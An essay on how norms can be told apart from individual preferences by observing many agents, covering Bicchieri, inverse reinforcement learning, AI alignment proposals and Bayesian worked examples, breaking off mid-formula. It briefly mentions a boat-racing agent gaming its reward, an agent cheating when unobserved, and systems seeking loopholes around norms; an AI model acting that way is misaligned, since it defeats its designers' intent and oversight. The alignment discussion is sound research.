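# Inferring Shared Norms from the Behaviour of Many Agents

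## Norms, preferences and what one person's behaviour can show

A social norm is a shared rule about which behaviour a group requires, allows or forbids. Few norms are written down, so newcomers have to work most of them out from what the group's members do, a task called norm inference. Psychologists study how people do this, and computer scientists try to build programs that can do it too.

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) opens with a stranger walking into a cafeteria in a country she knows little about. A few people are eating, and at the far end of the room is a rack for used trays, with no sign about using it. One diner gets up, carries his tray the length of the room and puts it in the rack. The walk took some effort, so he presumably had a reason, but a rule about returning trays would explain it as well as a personal liking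 for leaving a clean table.

Suppose the stranger stays (this part goes beyond Tan and Ong's story) and sees a student who is late for something, a man with a bad knee and a couple who have been arguing all return their trays. A single rule would explain this, whereas if preference were the explanation, people who otherwise seem to want quite different things would all have to like returning trays. The stranger could not have got this evidence by watching only the first diner, however closely. She still can't be sure there is a rule, because the cafeteria might refund a coin for every returned tray, which would give everybody the same reason to return theirs even if there were no rule.

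### Rules, wishes and what most people do

A rule that people should return their trays would be an obligation, a norm that requires an action. The other norm Tan and Ong consider, that people should not litter, is a prohibition, a norm that forbids an action. Compliance is acting as a norm requires, and violation is acting against it. In their version of the cafeteria story, a second diner walks out and leaves his tray behind, and a third loudly tells him off. The telling-off is a sanction, a response by others that penalises a violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) mentions sanctions ranging from disapproving body language, through gossip and ostracism, to physical violence. Some writers also count praise and status as positive sanctions, but only the narrower sense is needed here.

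The first diner may have acted on a personal liking. This is an idiosyncratic preference, a wish or habit of one individual that the group neither shares nor expects. Such a preference can also be a strict personal rule rather than a matter of pleasure, as when a clerk refuses every bribe in an office where everyone else takes them and nobody minds.

"Norm" also has a second, looser meaning. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes the descriptive norm, which is what most people do, from the injunctive norm, which is what most people approve or disapprove of. People often do what others approve of, so the two usually coincide and are easy to confuse, but they can differ. In one of the paper's experiments, 139 visitors to a hospital returned to their cars in a parking garage and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby.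 The experimenters had either cleaned the garage floor beforehand or covered it with rubbish. In the clean garage 11 percent of the drivers dropped the handbill, and in the dirty one 41 percent did. When a confederate had first dropped a handbill in plain view, the figures were 6 percent in the clean garage and 54 percent in the dirty one.

Cialdini and colleagues relied on earlier research showing that Americans widely disapprove of littering, and did not measure disapproval again in the garage. If that research is right, the injunctive norm was the same whether the floor was clean or dirty, but the share of drivers who littered nearly quadrupled when it was dirty. Someone counting handbills in the dirty garage would have identified the descriptive norm correctly, but might well have concluded that nobody there objects to littering.

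The word "norm" without an adjective means an injunctive norm. Tan and Ong set descriptive norms aside because an observer can learn them by looking. Inferring injunctive norms from descriptive ones is harder and takes two steps. A newcomer has to notice that a norm governs some behaviour, then work out which rule it is. The rule might be to return your tray, to leave the table as you found it, or to return your tray when the place is busy.

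### Bicchieri's account

*The Grammar of Society* (2006), by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, gives the most developed belief-based account of how a group that has a norm differs from one whose members merely act alike. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. On her definition, R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies in S, and prefers to follow R in S provided that they hold two beliefs: an empirical expectation that enough others follow R in S, and a normative expectation that enough others think they ought to follow it. Some people also need to believe that those others might punish them for breaking R. S must be a mixed-motive situation, in which interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from restraint. Returning trays fits well enough, since each diner would rather skip the walk but all of them would rather sit down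 at a clean table.

The normative expectation is a belief about other people's beliefs, which makes it different from a personal opinion about what one should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) draws on experiments in social psychology to argue that often only the belief about others affects what people do. A diner may think the tray rule is silly but follow it because he believes the other diners support it.

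The word "provided" is important in Bicchieri's definition because it makes following a norm conditional on beliefs about other people. A diner who follows a norm of returning trays would stop if he came to believe that nobody else returned them, or that nobody cared, whereas a diner who likes returning trays would carry on. The two behave exactly alike on an ordinary day, because they differ only in what they would do in circumstances that have not arisen.

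Bicchieri describes how to test for different motives behind the same behaviour, in reply to the objection that distinguishing them is pointless if observation cannot tell them apart. Her example is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Someone who cooperates might be a pure altruist, a benevolent person who feels good about helping, or a follower of a norm of cooperation. An experimenter can identify the altruist by telling the player that the other has defected and seeing whether she still cooperates. To separate the benevolent player from the norm follower, the experimenter can tell her that the other player will do the opposite of whatever she does, so she must either exploit or be exploited. The benevolent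 player should accept the loss if it is not too great, while a player who cooperates only because of the norm has no reason to.

This is a proposed experiment, and Bicchieri reports no results from it. But it suggests that one person's behaviour can show quite a lot if somebody can change that person's situation, which a newcomer who can only watch cannot do.

Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm can also exist without anyone following it. Her example is the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who had norms of reciprocity and went to great lengths to avoid triggering them. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour. They hunted alone and in secret, because a hunter who met someone on the way home would have had to share. An observer could have watched for weeks without seeing any act of reciprocity,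 even though the norm explains why the Ik mended roofs at night and hunted in secret.

Prohibitions raise a milder form of the same difficulty, because when a prohibition works, there is no forbidden behaviour to observe. In many places, people do not stare at passers-by. This could be because staring is forbidden or because people have little interest in strangers. Bicchieri thinks we cannot tell which without finding out what people believe and expect.

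Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, prefer to start from normative regularities, which are patterns of conformity that social pressure or sanctions maintain to some degree, whatever the people involved are thinking. They suspect that different mental processes sustain different norms, and even the same norm in different people. If they are right, an observer who sees both the conformity and the pressure has seen the norm itself. But if norms are made of beliefs, as Bicchieri holds, the observer has seen only a norm's effects and must infer the expectations behind them, which could in principle have been different.

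### Conventions and shared habits

Both views need to keep norms apart from other things that make people act alike. One is convention. On the floor of a stock exchange, in Bicchieri's example, a trader signals with her fingers how many shares she wants to buy or sell. She uses the signals the others use because she wants them to understand her. If she invents her own she loses the trade, and that is the end of it, because nobody thinks she has done wrong. Her own interest is enough to keep her in line once she knows what the others do. (The boundary can shift. Which side of the road to drive on is also a convention, but a driver who ignores it endangers other people, and they blame him for it. Bicchieri expects conventions of that sort to turn into full social norms.)

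Shared habit is the other pattern that can be mistaken for a norm, and it probably causes more trouble. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter. They expect each other to, and might be surprised to see someone without one. But each resident wears a coat because it is cold, and would do so even if everyone else stopped. Video of a Pittsburgh street in January would show nearly everyone in a coat, agreement as strong as any norm produces, without a norm causing it.

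The same conduct can be a norm in one group and not in another. At an office with a "dress-down Friday", most people wear casual clothes, but anyone who prefers a suit may wear one. In a Los Angeles street gang, a dress code can signal loyalty, and members punish those who break it. Photographs of the two groups might show equally uniform clothing. The groups differ in how people react to someone who dresses differently, and that reaction never happens in a group where everyone conforms.

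### Fitting a reward to one person

Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual computational method for inferring wishes from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number for how desirable it is, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses the inverse problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal. The learner gets an individual demonstration, a record of what one agent did, and looks for a reward function that makes those actions good choices. This requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the three standard assumptions as very simple, and all of them have the agent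 picking the best action with some noise. None of them represents rules separately from rewards. So if the first diner returns his tray only because he must, the learner can account for this only by assigning a high reward to a tray in the rack, which makes him seem to want what the rule requires.

This does no harm to predictions of what he will do at lunch tomorrow, but it causes errors when he goes somewhere else. A learner that concludes he likes racked trays will expect him to get up in a restaurant with waiters and look for somewhere to put his plate. If its job were to help him, it would also misjudge what to do. Treating the norm as his preference is sometimes correct, since people do internalise norms and come to want what the rule requires, but the learner cannot tell whether he has done so.

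More footage of the same man eating in the same cafeteria would not help, because many different reward functions fit any given behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits all behaviour, because it makes no action better than any other. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even a learner with perfect information about optimal behaviour cannot determine the true reward. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the true explanation. Better algorithms have not removed the problem, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as ill-posed.

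Variation does help. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study the related problem of separating what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about the welfare of others. They find that a learner can do this reliably when the agents appear in different groups. An agent's own tastes stay the same from group to group, while the companions whose welfare it considers change.

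### Many people in one place

Norm inference can use the reverse arrangement, holding the group fixed and varying the person. The data are then a behavioural distribution, which records how often each action occurs across the members of a group in each situation. In the cafeteria, this would be the share of diners who return their trays, counted separately for people in a hurry and people at leisure, and for those sitting near the rack and far from it. Desires belong to individuals, so what one diner wants is weak evidence of what another wants, whereas a norm, if there is one, applies to all of them. Tan and Ong base their model on this difference. If people with conflicting wishes all do the same burdensome thing, explaining it by their separate wishes requires another coincidence for each additional person.

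Who returns their trays, and in what situation, matters as much as how many people do. Convenience could explain the behaviour if only the diners near the rack return their trays, but not if the late student and the man with the bad knee do so as reliably as anyone. Differences in what people want may even help a learner detect prohibitions, because in a large and varied enough crowd somebody ought to have wanted to do the thing that nobody does. But this argument only works if the learner already has a fair idea of what people want, which is part of what it is trying to find out. The research questions in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) include how to tell individual norms from societal ones and how to detect prohibitions that nobody enforces.

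Pooling the behaviour of many people removes explanations that differ from person to person, but leaves every explanation they have in common. A norm is one such explanation, but so are the cold weather that explains the coats and the coin refund on the trays. The weather and the refund are shared non-normative causes, and adding more people of the same kind, in the same situation, does not rule them out. A behavioural distribution can therefore resolve the stranger's doubt about whether the first diner was acting on a private liking, but leave open whether the whole room is following a norm. Under what conditions does it reveal a norm?

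## The case for having AI systems infer norms, and the objections

Some researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people would want, hope to build machines that join human groups as newcomers do and work out the rules by watching. Most alignment work has instead tried to capture what individuals prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge two assumptions they attribute to the dominant practice: that preferences adequately represent human values, and that AI systems should be aligned with those preferences to behave safely. The case for learning norms starts from a more practical worry, which is that nobody can list in advance everything a machine should avoid.

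### Gaps in every instruction

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw their argument from law and economics. An employer would ideally write a complete contingent contract, which fixes the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. Economists have recognised for decades that this is usually impossible, because people cannot foresee every circumstance, courts cannot verify some of what matters, and drafting costs money. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop.

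Designers of reward functions run into a similar problem. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to go round in circles hitting targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such errors are routine and largely unavoidable.

The main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. In legal language, her contract has an implied term, which neither she nor her employer wrote but which comes from the laws and norms around them.

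Adding a penalty for broken vases would fix only this case. Suppose the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, and nobody cares about the vase. Or suppose the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. The worker can handle all of these cases because she can predict what the people around her would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines to have the same ability, and conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on norms from outside the reward function. They also distinguish this research programme from learning preferences, because it studies durable patterns across a group.

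The analogy is weaker on motive. The worker avoids the vase partly because she needs her job, but a robot has no such need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that outside penalties are hard to transfer to machines. They suggest building in something like guilt, so that the system penalizes an action whenever it predicts that a community would judge it wrongful.

### Learning what not to do

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes a more modest case in *Following human norms* (2019). An AI system would have to learn people's values to do exactly what they want. Shah thinks people can probably manage without such a system, as long as their AI systems never fail so badly that people lose the chance to keep learning and building better ones. He therefore splits value learning into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He expects ordinary AI research to keep making progress on what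 to do. Catastrophe comes from a system that does not know what not to do, and he proposes that systems could learn this by inferring norms, as children learn not to litter or take other people's things.

A reader commented on the essay that learning norms differs from learning values in three ways, and Shah agreed. First, norms mostly forbid actions, although some require them, such as a duty to help an injured person in the street. Second, norms rule out some actions and leave the agent free to choose among the rest, whereas a reward function ranks every course of action and so picks out a best one. Third, norms belong to groups, as with the side of the road people drive on.

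Shah expects norms to be easier to learn than the full set of human values, for several reasons. Nobody has defined human values well, and it is unclear how far people have settled values at all. People do learn the norms of their societies, which shows that the task is possible. Researchers also know many of these norms already, so they can check whether a machine has learned them. Shah does not claim that inferring norms is easier than other approaches to safety, such as corrigibility (designing a system to accept correction).

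He suggests two ways to start. One is for a robot to infer norms from its surroundings. If it sees a clean carpet, it could infer that people are not supposed to cross it in muddy shoes, because otherwise the carpet would be dirty. But someone might just clean the carpet often, so the robot would face the same doubt as the stranger in the cafeteria. The other is to draw on research on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to cooperate with a team it has never practised with.

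Shah grants that a system which followed norms would still not be aligned with human values. He also notes that most AI methods work by maximising something, and it is not obvious how to express norm-following that way. In their argument about contracts, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield claim that alignment requires learning norms, while Shah thinks that learning norms might be enough to avoid catastrophe. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

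### Why copying people is not enough

In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski uses language to explain why a machine can't learn norms just by behaving as people do. People make typing errors and slips of the tongue, and a child learning to speak has to tell these from correct usage. A program trained to match the text people write will misspell words about as often as they do. But most people spell most words correctly, so frequency is still very good evidence of correct spelling. Demski argues that behaviour contains a great deal of information about norms, but that a learner needs something more to separate the norms from the mistakes.

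Demski also wants the learner to use feedback, both on what it does and on how it thinks. Fluent speakers are better at recognising mistakes than at avoiding them, so they can often correct a sentence after they have said it. He adds explicit rules, such as those in a grammar book, which hold in typical cases and fail in odd ones. He treats none of this as final. Teachers make mistakes and dictionaries contain misprints, so a learner must be able to stop trusting any particular source. In the later *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he connects this to the lack of a perfect loss function, the score that a program tries to reduce during training. Without a perfect one, designers cannot simply choose a loss function and optimise it.

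If feedback can be wrong, the learner needs feedback about the feedback, and then feedback about that. Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman describe this regress in their review of Demski's proposal. Demski hopes that a system could learn all these levels together. He tried one formal method, recursive quantilizers, and concluded that it did not meet his requirements.

Jérémy also objects to the example because he thinks there is no single correct way to use language. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and good writing means something different for each. He is right that a learner should not look for one standard behind all uses of English. But the objection barely weakens Demski's argument about copying, because a misprint is a mistake in both a newspaper and a novel.

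An AI system will not detect a widespread mistake by watching more people. Seeing how people correct each other may help, because they correct misspellings more readily than someone's choice of adjectives.

### Normative competence

Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell put sanctions, such as complaints, at the centre of their 2026 research agenda on AI agents in democracies. They want agents to have normative competence, by which they mean the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust. For example, an agent might notice that customers have started to complain, realise that they object to a price rise during a flood, and lower the price.

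The agenda is based on a theory of how groups keep order. Members have to agree on which actions deserve punishment, and then be willing to punish them. In modern states, courts and legislatures decide which actions are punishable, but in a small group the rules may exist only in custom. An observer can then infer them from behaviour. An action is allowed if people reliably choose it without being punished, and forbidden if it would serve somebody's interest but people reliably avoid it or suffer for it. This test, too, depends on already knowing something about what people want.

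The agenda also has a mathematical version. The agent faces an unknown social environment θ = (C, σ, π\*). C labels each action in each situation as permissible or not, σ describes how others respond to violations, and π\* describes everyone's behaviour in an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. The agent starts with beliefs about θ and revises them as it gets feedback. It is ε-normatively competent if its performance across a given range of environments is within ε of that of an agent that knew θ from the start. When the only way to discover a rule is to break it and be punished, ε cannot shrink to zero, because the punishment lowers the agent's performance. An agent that learns the rule by seeing someone else punished loses less.

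A very competent agent could still cheat effectively, since it would know when nobody was looking. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore define normative compliance separately. They measure it by sanction regret, the number of sanctionable actions, detected or not, that an agent takes beyond those it would take in the equilibrium. They model this on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined observer whose view a person uses to judge whether an act deserves blame, even if nobody will blame them.

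Some proponents of having AI systems infer norms do not expect observation to settle every case. Suppose an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local politician urges it to drop a firm that opposed his re-election. Its instructions mention only price, quality and reliability, and past behaviour may give no clear guide either. For such cases, these proponents suggest new public bodies called Model Specification Institutions. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would publish standards that agents could consult when deciding what to do.

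### A list of norms, or whatever the norms are

An engineer could infer a town's norms this year and store them in a machine as a fixed list. A second machine could treat the same list as its current best guess about the town's norms and keep revising it. The two machines might act identically at first. If the town later begins to require seat belts, the first will keep driving people without them until somebody updates its list, while the second can learn of the change from what people do and what they object to.

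Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a machine that can read a community's norms, "whatever its content", and keep revising its understanding of them. They think building in a particular community's norms is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Shah interprets this as a warning against designers defining the norms themselves, and sees no conflict with having the machine learn them. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) similarly criticises constitutions and other static documents for AI, and argues that systems should adapt as a society's norms change.

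A fixed list of norms has the advantage that people can inspect it before the machine starts work, and it will not get worse if the agents around the machine start behaving worse. A machine that aims to follow whatever the norms are will follow bad changes as well as good ones, and someone who staged enough misleading behaviour might fool it. That aim still seems the better reading of what norm inference is for, but it makes some of the objections harder to answer.

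### Different groups, different norms

Norms vary between groups and situations, and they change over time. *Normativity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of hitting someone, which is acceptable in a boxing match but forbidden in daily life. This variation is a strong objection to giving a machine a fixed list of norms, and part of the reason to have it keep learning them.

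The system must still identify whose behaviour to learn from. Men are expected to cover their heads in many synagogues and uncover them in many churches. If a learner mixed observations from both, it might find that about half the men wore hats and infer that hats were optional. Combining many people's behaviour helps only if they share the norm, and working out who shares it may be as hard as working out the norm. Another reader raised a version of this problem with Shah, pointing out that large, old or diverse groups do not have one stable set of norms. Shah agreed that a learner would have to deal with this.

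Groups also overlap. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell note that American religious groups are allowed to shun members who dress immodestly but not to physically abuse children, because national law limits what smaller groups can decide. An agent could learn such limits along with the norms. This helps when the boundaries are settled, but much less when two groups disagree about which has authority.

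### Harmful norms

Some widely held norms are bad. In much of the American South before the civil rights laws, an observer watching restaurants would have correctly inferred a norm against seating Black customers beside white ones, and better inference would only have made the observer more certain of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that norms can be more or less fair and are open to criticism and change, but a machine that simply followed them would reinforce whatever norms already existed. It might also enforce them on others, since Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want AI agents to help enforce norms, for instance by refusing to deal with firms that break the law.

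Their best answer is that an agent should follow the whole system of norms, including the wider rules that restrain local ones and the procedures people use to change norms. They also want agents to distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mere failure to follow it, so that an agent need not treat a protester like a cheat.

This works when a local norm conflicts with a better one that has more authority, but fails when every level of authority supports the harmful norm. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell write about avoiding "fair" punishment, but their mathematical definitions would treat a sanction for serving the wrong customer the same as a sanction for fraud. Designers could add fixed limits that no amount of observed behaviour could override, such as a ban on racial discrimination. That seems sensible, but someone would have to choose those limits on the basis of more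 than norm inference alone.

### Norms that are silent

Existing norms developed around what humans can do. A comment on Shah's essay imagines a society with a strong norm that people may say whatever they like and should try to be interesting. This norm does little harm among people because there is a limit to how interesting they can be. A much more capable AI might follow the same norm and produce a sequence of words that completely captured its listeners' minds. Shah accepted that this could be a problem and connected it with his worry that powerful AI would bring new technologies so quickly that norms would have to change quickly too.

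Behavioural data give almost no help here, because an action's absence can suggest a prohibition only if people are able to take that action. Shah also worries that when norms block a goal-directed system's plan, it will look for the nearest plan they allow. He thinks this is very likely if the norms are hardcoded and never updated. Norms that evolve might avoid the problem, but they would have to change as fast as the world does.

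The best reply is that people apply norms to new cases all the time. The worker carrying boxes may never have met a vase before, but she can still predict what people would think if she broke it. A machine might do the same with a new technology, and ask a human jury when it was unsure. This would work only if the machine asked before it acted and the jury understood the action well enough to judge it. People could probably judge a new sales technique. It is much less clear that they could judge a plan whose effects none of them could foresee. If they couldn't, the machine would have no community verdict to predict.

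### What is common and what is right

Even a perfect account of a group's norms would only describe what its members approve and disapprove of, and would not show that they were right. Philosophers usually trace this point to David Hume, who complained of arguments that move from what is the case to what ought to be without justifying the step. More data cannot justify that step, because doing so requires a moral argument.

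Proponents of norm inference need not claim that it supplies that step. A guest can take off her shoes at the door to respect the rule of the house without believing that wearing shoes indoors is wrong. Shah similarly hopes that norm-following machines would leave people in charge while people work out what their values are. But the guest has a reason to respect the rule, and designers need a reason to make a machine respect norms. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose the principle that AI agents should not displace people's power to determine the norms, laws and values of their own communities. Designers have to defend that principle with moral and political arguments, because a community's behaviour cannot show that a machine ought to defer to the community.

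Observation can be more useful for judging whether a common action reflects a norm at all, because a norm makes some patterns of behaviour more likely than people's individual preferences alone would.

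## The mathematics of telling a norm from a preference

The stranger in the cafeteria can work out how much evidence each returned tray provides for a norm if she has a model of why people return trays, such as the simple one from Tan and Ong.

Let N = 1 if the cafeteria has a norm of returning trays, and N = 0 if it has none. Let D₁ = 1 if the first diner likes returning trays and 0 if he doesn't, and let A₁ = 1 if he returns his tray and 0 if he leaves it. Define D₂ and A₂ in the same way for the second diner, and so on for the rest. The single N affects every A, whereas each D affects only that diner's A.

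Tan and Ong's version has two people, a diner and an onlooker who may object when the diner leaves a tray behind. The version here replaces the onlooker with more diners. It also assumes that a norm does not change what people like, which Tan and Ong do not assume in some of the variants they tested on people.

The numbers are illustrative. Before she sees anything, the stranger thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a tray norm. If there is one, every diner returns the tray 90 percent of the time, whether or not they like doing so. If there is none, the 25 percent of diners who like returning trays do so 90 percent of the time, and the rest do so 10 percent of the time. A randomly chosen diner in a cafeteria without the norm therefore returns the tray with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

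### Bayes' rule and a single tray

Suppose there are a hundred cafeterias like this one, and we observe one diner in each. Twenty cafeterias have the norm, and 18 of their diners return their trays. Eighty have no norm, and 24 of their diners return theirs. If the stranger sees a diner return a tray, she is in one of 42 cafeterias, 18 of which have the norm. Her estimate should rise from 20 percent to 43 percent.

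Bayes' rule does the same sum for any observations. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(observations | N = 1) / P(observations | N = 0)

The vertical bar means "given". The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observations are if the norm exists than if it does not. For one returned tray, it is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. The stranger's odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and multiplying by 3 raises them to 0.75, which is a probability of 43 percent, as before.

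A tray left on the table would have changed her estimate more. Its ratio is 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh, which would have lowered the estimate to about 3 percent.

The returned tray also changes her view of the man who carried it. In a cafeteria with no norm, three returned trays in four come from people who like returning them. In a cafeteria with the norm, a returned tray is no evidence of what the person likes. Averaging over both possibilities, she should now think there is a 54 percent chance that he likes returning trays, up from 25 percent.

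### Ten meals or ten people

Suppose she watches the same man at ten meals and he returns his tray at nine of them. If there is a norm, the probability of nine returns and one lapse, in any particular order, is 0.9⁹ × 0.1. If there is no norm, she has to allow for both kinds of man:

P(nine of ten | N = 0) = 0.25 × (0.9⁹ × 0.1) + 0.75 × (0.1⁹ × 0.9)

The last term is the chance that a man who doesn't like returning trays did it nine times anyway. It is less than one in a billion. Leaving it out gives a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.25 = 4, and her estimate reaches 50 percent.

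After watching a diner return his tray at three or four meals, an observer is almost sure that he either obeys a norm or likes returning trays. Both explanations predict that he will return it at the next meal, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a norm will stay where it is however long she watches him. For a single person, that ratio can never exceed one divided by the share of people who would want to do the thing anyway.

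Now suppose she watches ten different people at one meal each, and nine return their trays. Without a norm, each person decides for their own reasons, so the probabilities multiply to 0.3⁹ × 0.7. The likelihood ratio is 3⁹ / 7, or about 2,800, and her estimate rises to 99.9 percent. The table gives the likelihood ratio at several stages, with the resulting probability of a norm in brackets.

| Trays returned | All by one person | Each by a different person |
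|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 3 (43%) | 3 (43%) |
| 2 of 2 | 3.9 (49%) | 9 (69%) |
| 3 of 3 | 4.0 (50%) | 27 (87%) |
| 9 of 10 | 4.0 (50%) | 2,800 (99.9%) |

When no norm applies, watching one person repeatedly is still a good way to learn what that person wants. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) simulates an observer who does this with one chooser, and the observer's estimates approach the chooser's true preferences. Watching the other diners also changes the stranger's view of the first man. Once she is confident of the norm, her estimate of the probability that he likes returning trays falls back to 25 percent, although she has learned nothing more about him.

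If the one man returns his tray at only one meal in ten, the same arithmetic gives evidence of about 30 million to one against the norm, which is far too strong to draw from one person. This happens because the model assumes that a norm works equally well on everybody. If instead 5 percent of people ignore the norm and return trays 10 percent of the time, no single person's behaviour can give odds of more than 15 to one against the norm, and the ratio from ten different people falls only from about 2,800 to 2,600.

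### Shared tastes

The stranger multiplied the ten probabilities because she assumed that one diner's tastes are no guide to another's. But perhaps the cafeteria is popular with off-duty waiters who can't bear a dirty table. Suppose that, if there is no norm, there is a 5 percent chance that everyone here likes returning trays. The probability of nine returns in ten without a norm becomes:

0.05 × (0.9⁹ × 0.1) + 0.95 × (0.3⁹ × 0.7)

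The first term is now much larger than the second. The likelihood ratio drops from 2,800 to just under 20, and the stranger's estimate from 99.9 percent to 83 percent. A bigger crowd could not raise the ratio above 1 / 0.05, or 20, because a hundred waiters would return their trays as reliably as ten.

People who eat together have often chosen each other's company, so they are more likely to share tastes. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, as one of two nearly ubiquitous problems in studies of social influence. In its example, two students become friends because both have recently been injured, and their injuries also change their weight. Someone who saw only the friendship and the weights might conclude that one student had influenced the other's weight.

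The stranger may also be wrong about how popular returning trays is. If 60 percent of diners would return their trays without a norm, rather than 30 percent, nine returns in ten give a ratio of only about 10, and her estimate reaches 71 percent. If she treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the ratio is about 4, hardly more than she would get from watching one man for ten meals. Ninety returns out of a hundred would raise it only to about 13. The original ratio of 2,800 therefore depended mostly on what she already knew about people's tastes.

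She can get some of that knowledge from how much effort the action takes. She may not know how many people like returning trays, but she can be fairly sure that few like it enough to do it when they are late. Say 5 percent of people in a hurry would return a tray without a norm, and 60 percent would with one. A single return by someone in a hurry then has a ratio of 12, and raises her estimate from 20 percent to 75 percent. Under the original numbers, she would have to see more than two unhurried diners return their trays for her estimate to rise as much.

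### Copying

If ten people return their trays and each decides independently, the likelihood ratio is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But if nine of them copied the first, and would have done so whether or not there was a norm, their behaviour adds no evidence. The ratio stays at 3 and the estimate at 43 percent. A learner who treats all ten returns as independent decisions will be almost certain of a norm based on one person's behaviour.

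Partial copying weakens the evidence less than full copying does. If each diner after the first has a 50 percent chance of copying the person before and otherwise decides alone, ten returns give a ratio of about 91 and an estimate of 96 percent. Copying also happens in practice. In the garage experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, drivers on a dirty floor littered more after watching someone else do it.

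In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) prove that when unobserved traits affect both who befriends whom and how people act, an observer cannot isolate one friend's influence on another without strong further assumptions. For example, if Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does, he may be following Joey's example. But a shared love of thrills may have made them friends and also made them both jump, or they may both be escaping a bridge that is collapsing.

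They also show how the reverse mistake can arise. In their simulations, choices that spread between similar friends come to correlate with a lasting trait of those friends, even when the trait has no effect on the choice. A norm learner could take this correlation as evidence that people with the trait share a taste.

To rule out copying, the stranger can watch diners who come on different days from the first man or leave before he gets up.

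### A common incentive

Suppose a norm or a coin refund, each by itself, would make people return trays 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is then 0.9/0.9 = 1 for each returned tray and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for each tray left behind. If an observer starts out thinking a norm is four times as likely as a refund, she will still think so after seeing a thousand trays.

This is a failure of identifiability. To tell a norm from a preference for the coin, the stranger needs a day when the incentive changes. Suppose the refund machine breaks. If there is a norm, 90 percent of diners still return their trays, but if people only wanted the coin, the figure falls back to 30 percent. Each tray returned that day gives a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the norm, and five trays returned by different people give a combined ratio of 243.

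*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) establishes when this remedy works for rewards. It starts with one expert who acts optimally, apart from a known tendency to vary its actions. Whatever long-run values an observer assigns to the |S| states of the world, some reward function fits the expert's behaviour, so |S| numbers are undetermined. A second expert with the same reward in a different environment adds another |S| unknowns, but the reward now has to satisfy both sets of equations. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is determined, up to adding a constant, exactly when the matrix of the combined equations has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that there is one fewer independent equation than there are unknowns.

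A second expert in an identical environment adds no new constraints if both experts value the future in the same way, just as a second diner doesn't help us tell whether a norm or a refund explains the behaviour. Experts who value the future differently can also supply the missing constraints, even in a single environment.

Sometimes no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward. Rolland and colleagues show this for environments containing something that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. An expert might get a reward for sunshine, but nobody can bring sunshine about, so the reward never affects a choice. For the same reason, missing it often doesn't harm predictions.

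### Things people don't do

The same arithmetic works for prohibitions. Suppose the cafeteria puts out free desserts and the stranger wonders whether taking a second one is forbidden. If it is, 0.5 percent of diners take one anyway. If it isn't, the share who take one is the share who are tempted, t. Each diner who abstains then has a likelihood ratio of:

(1 − 0.005) / (1 − t)

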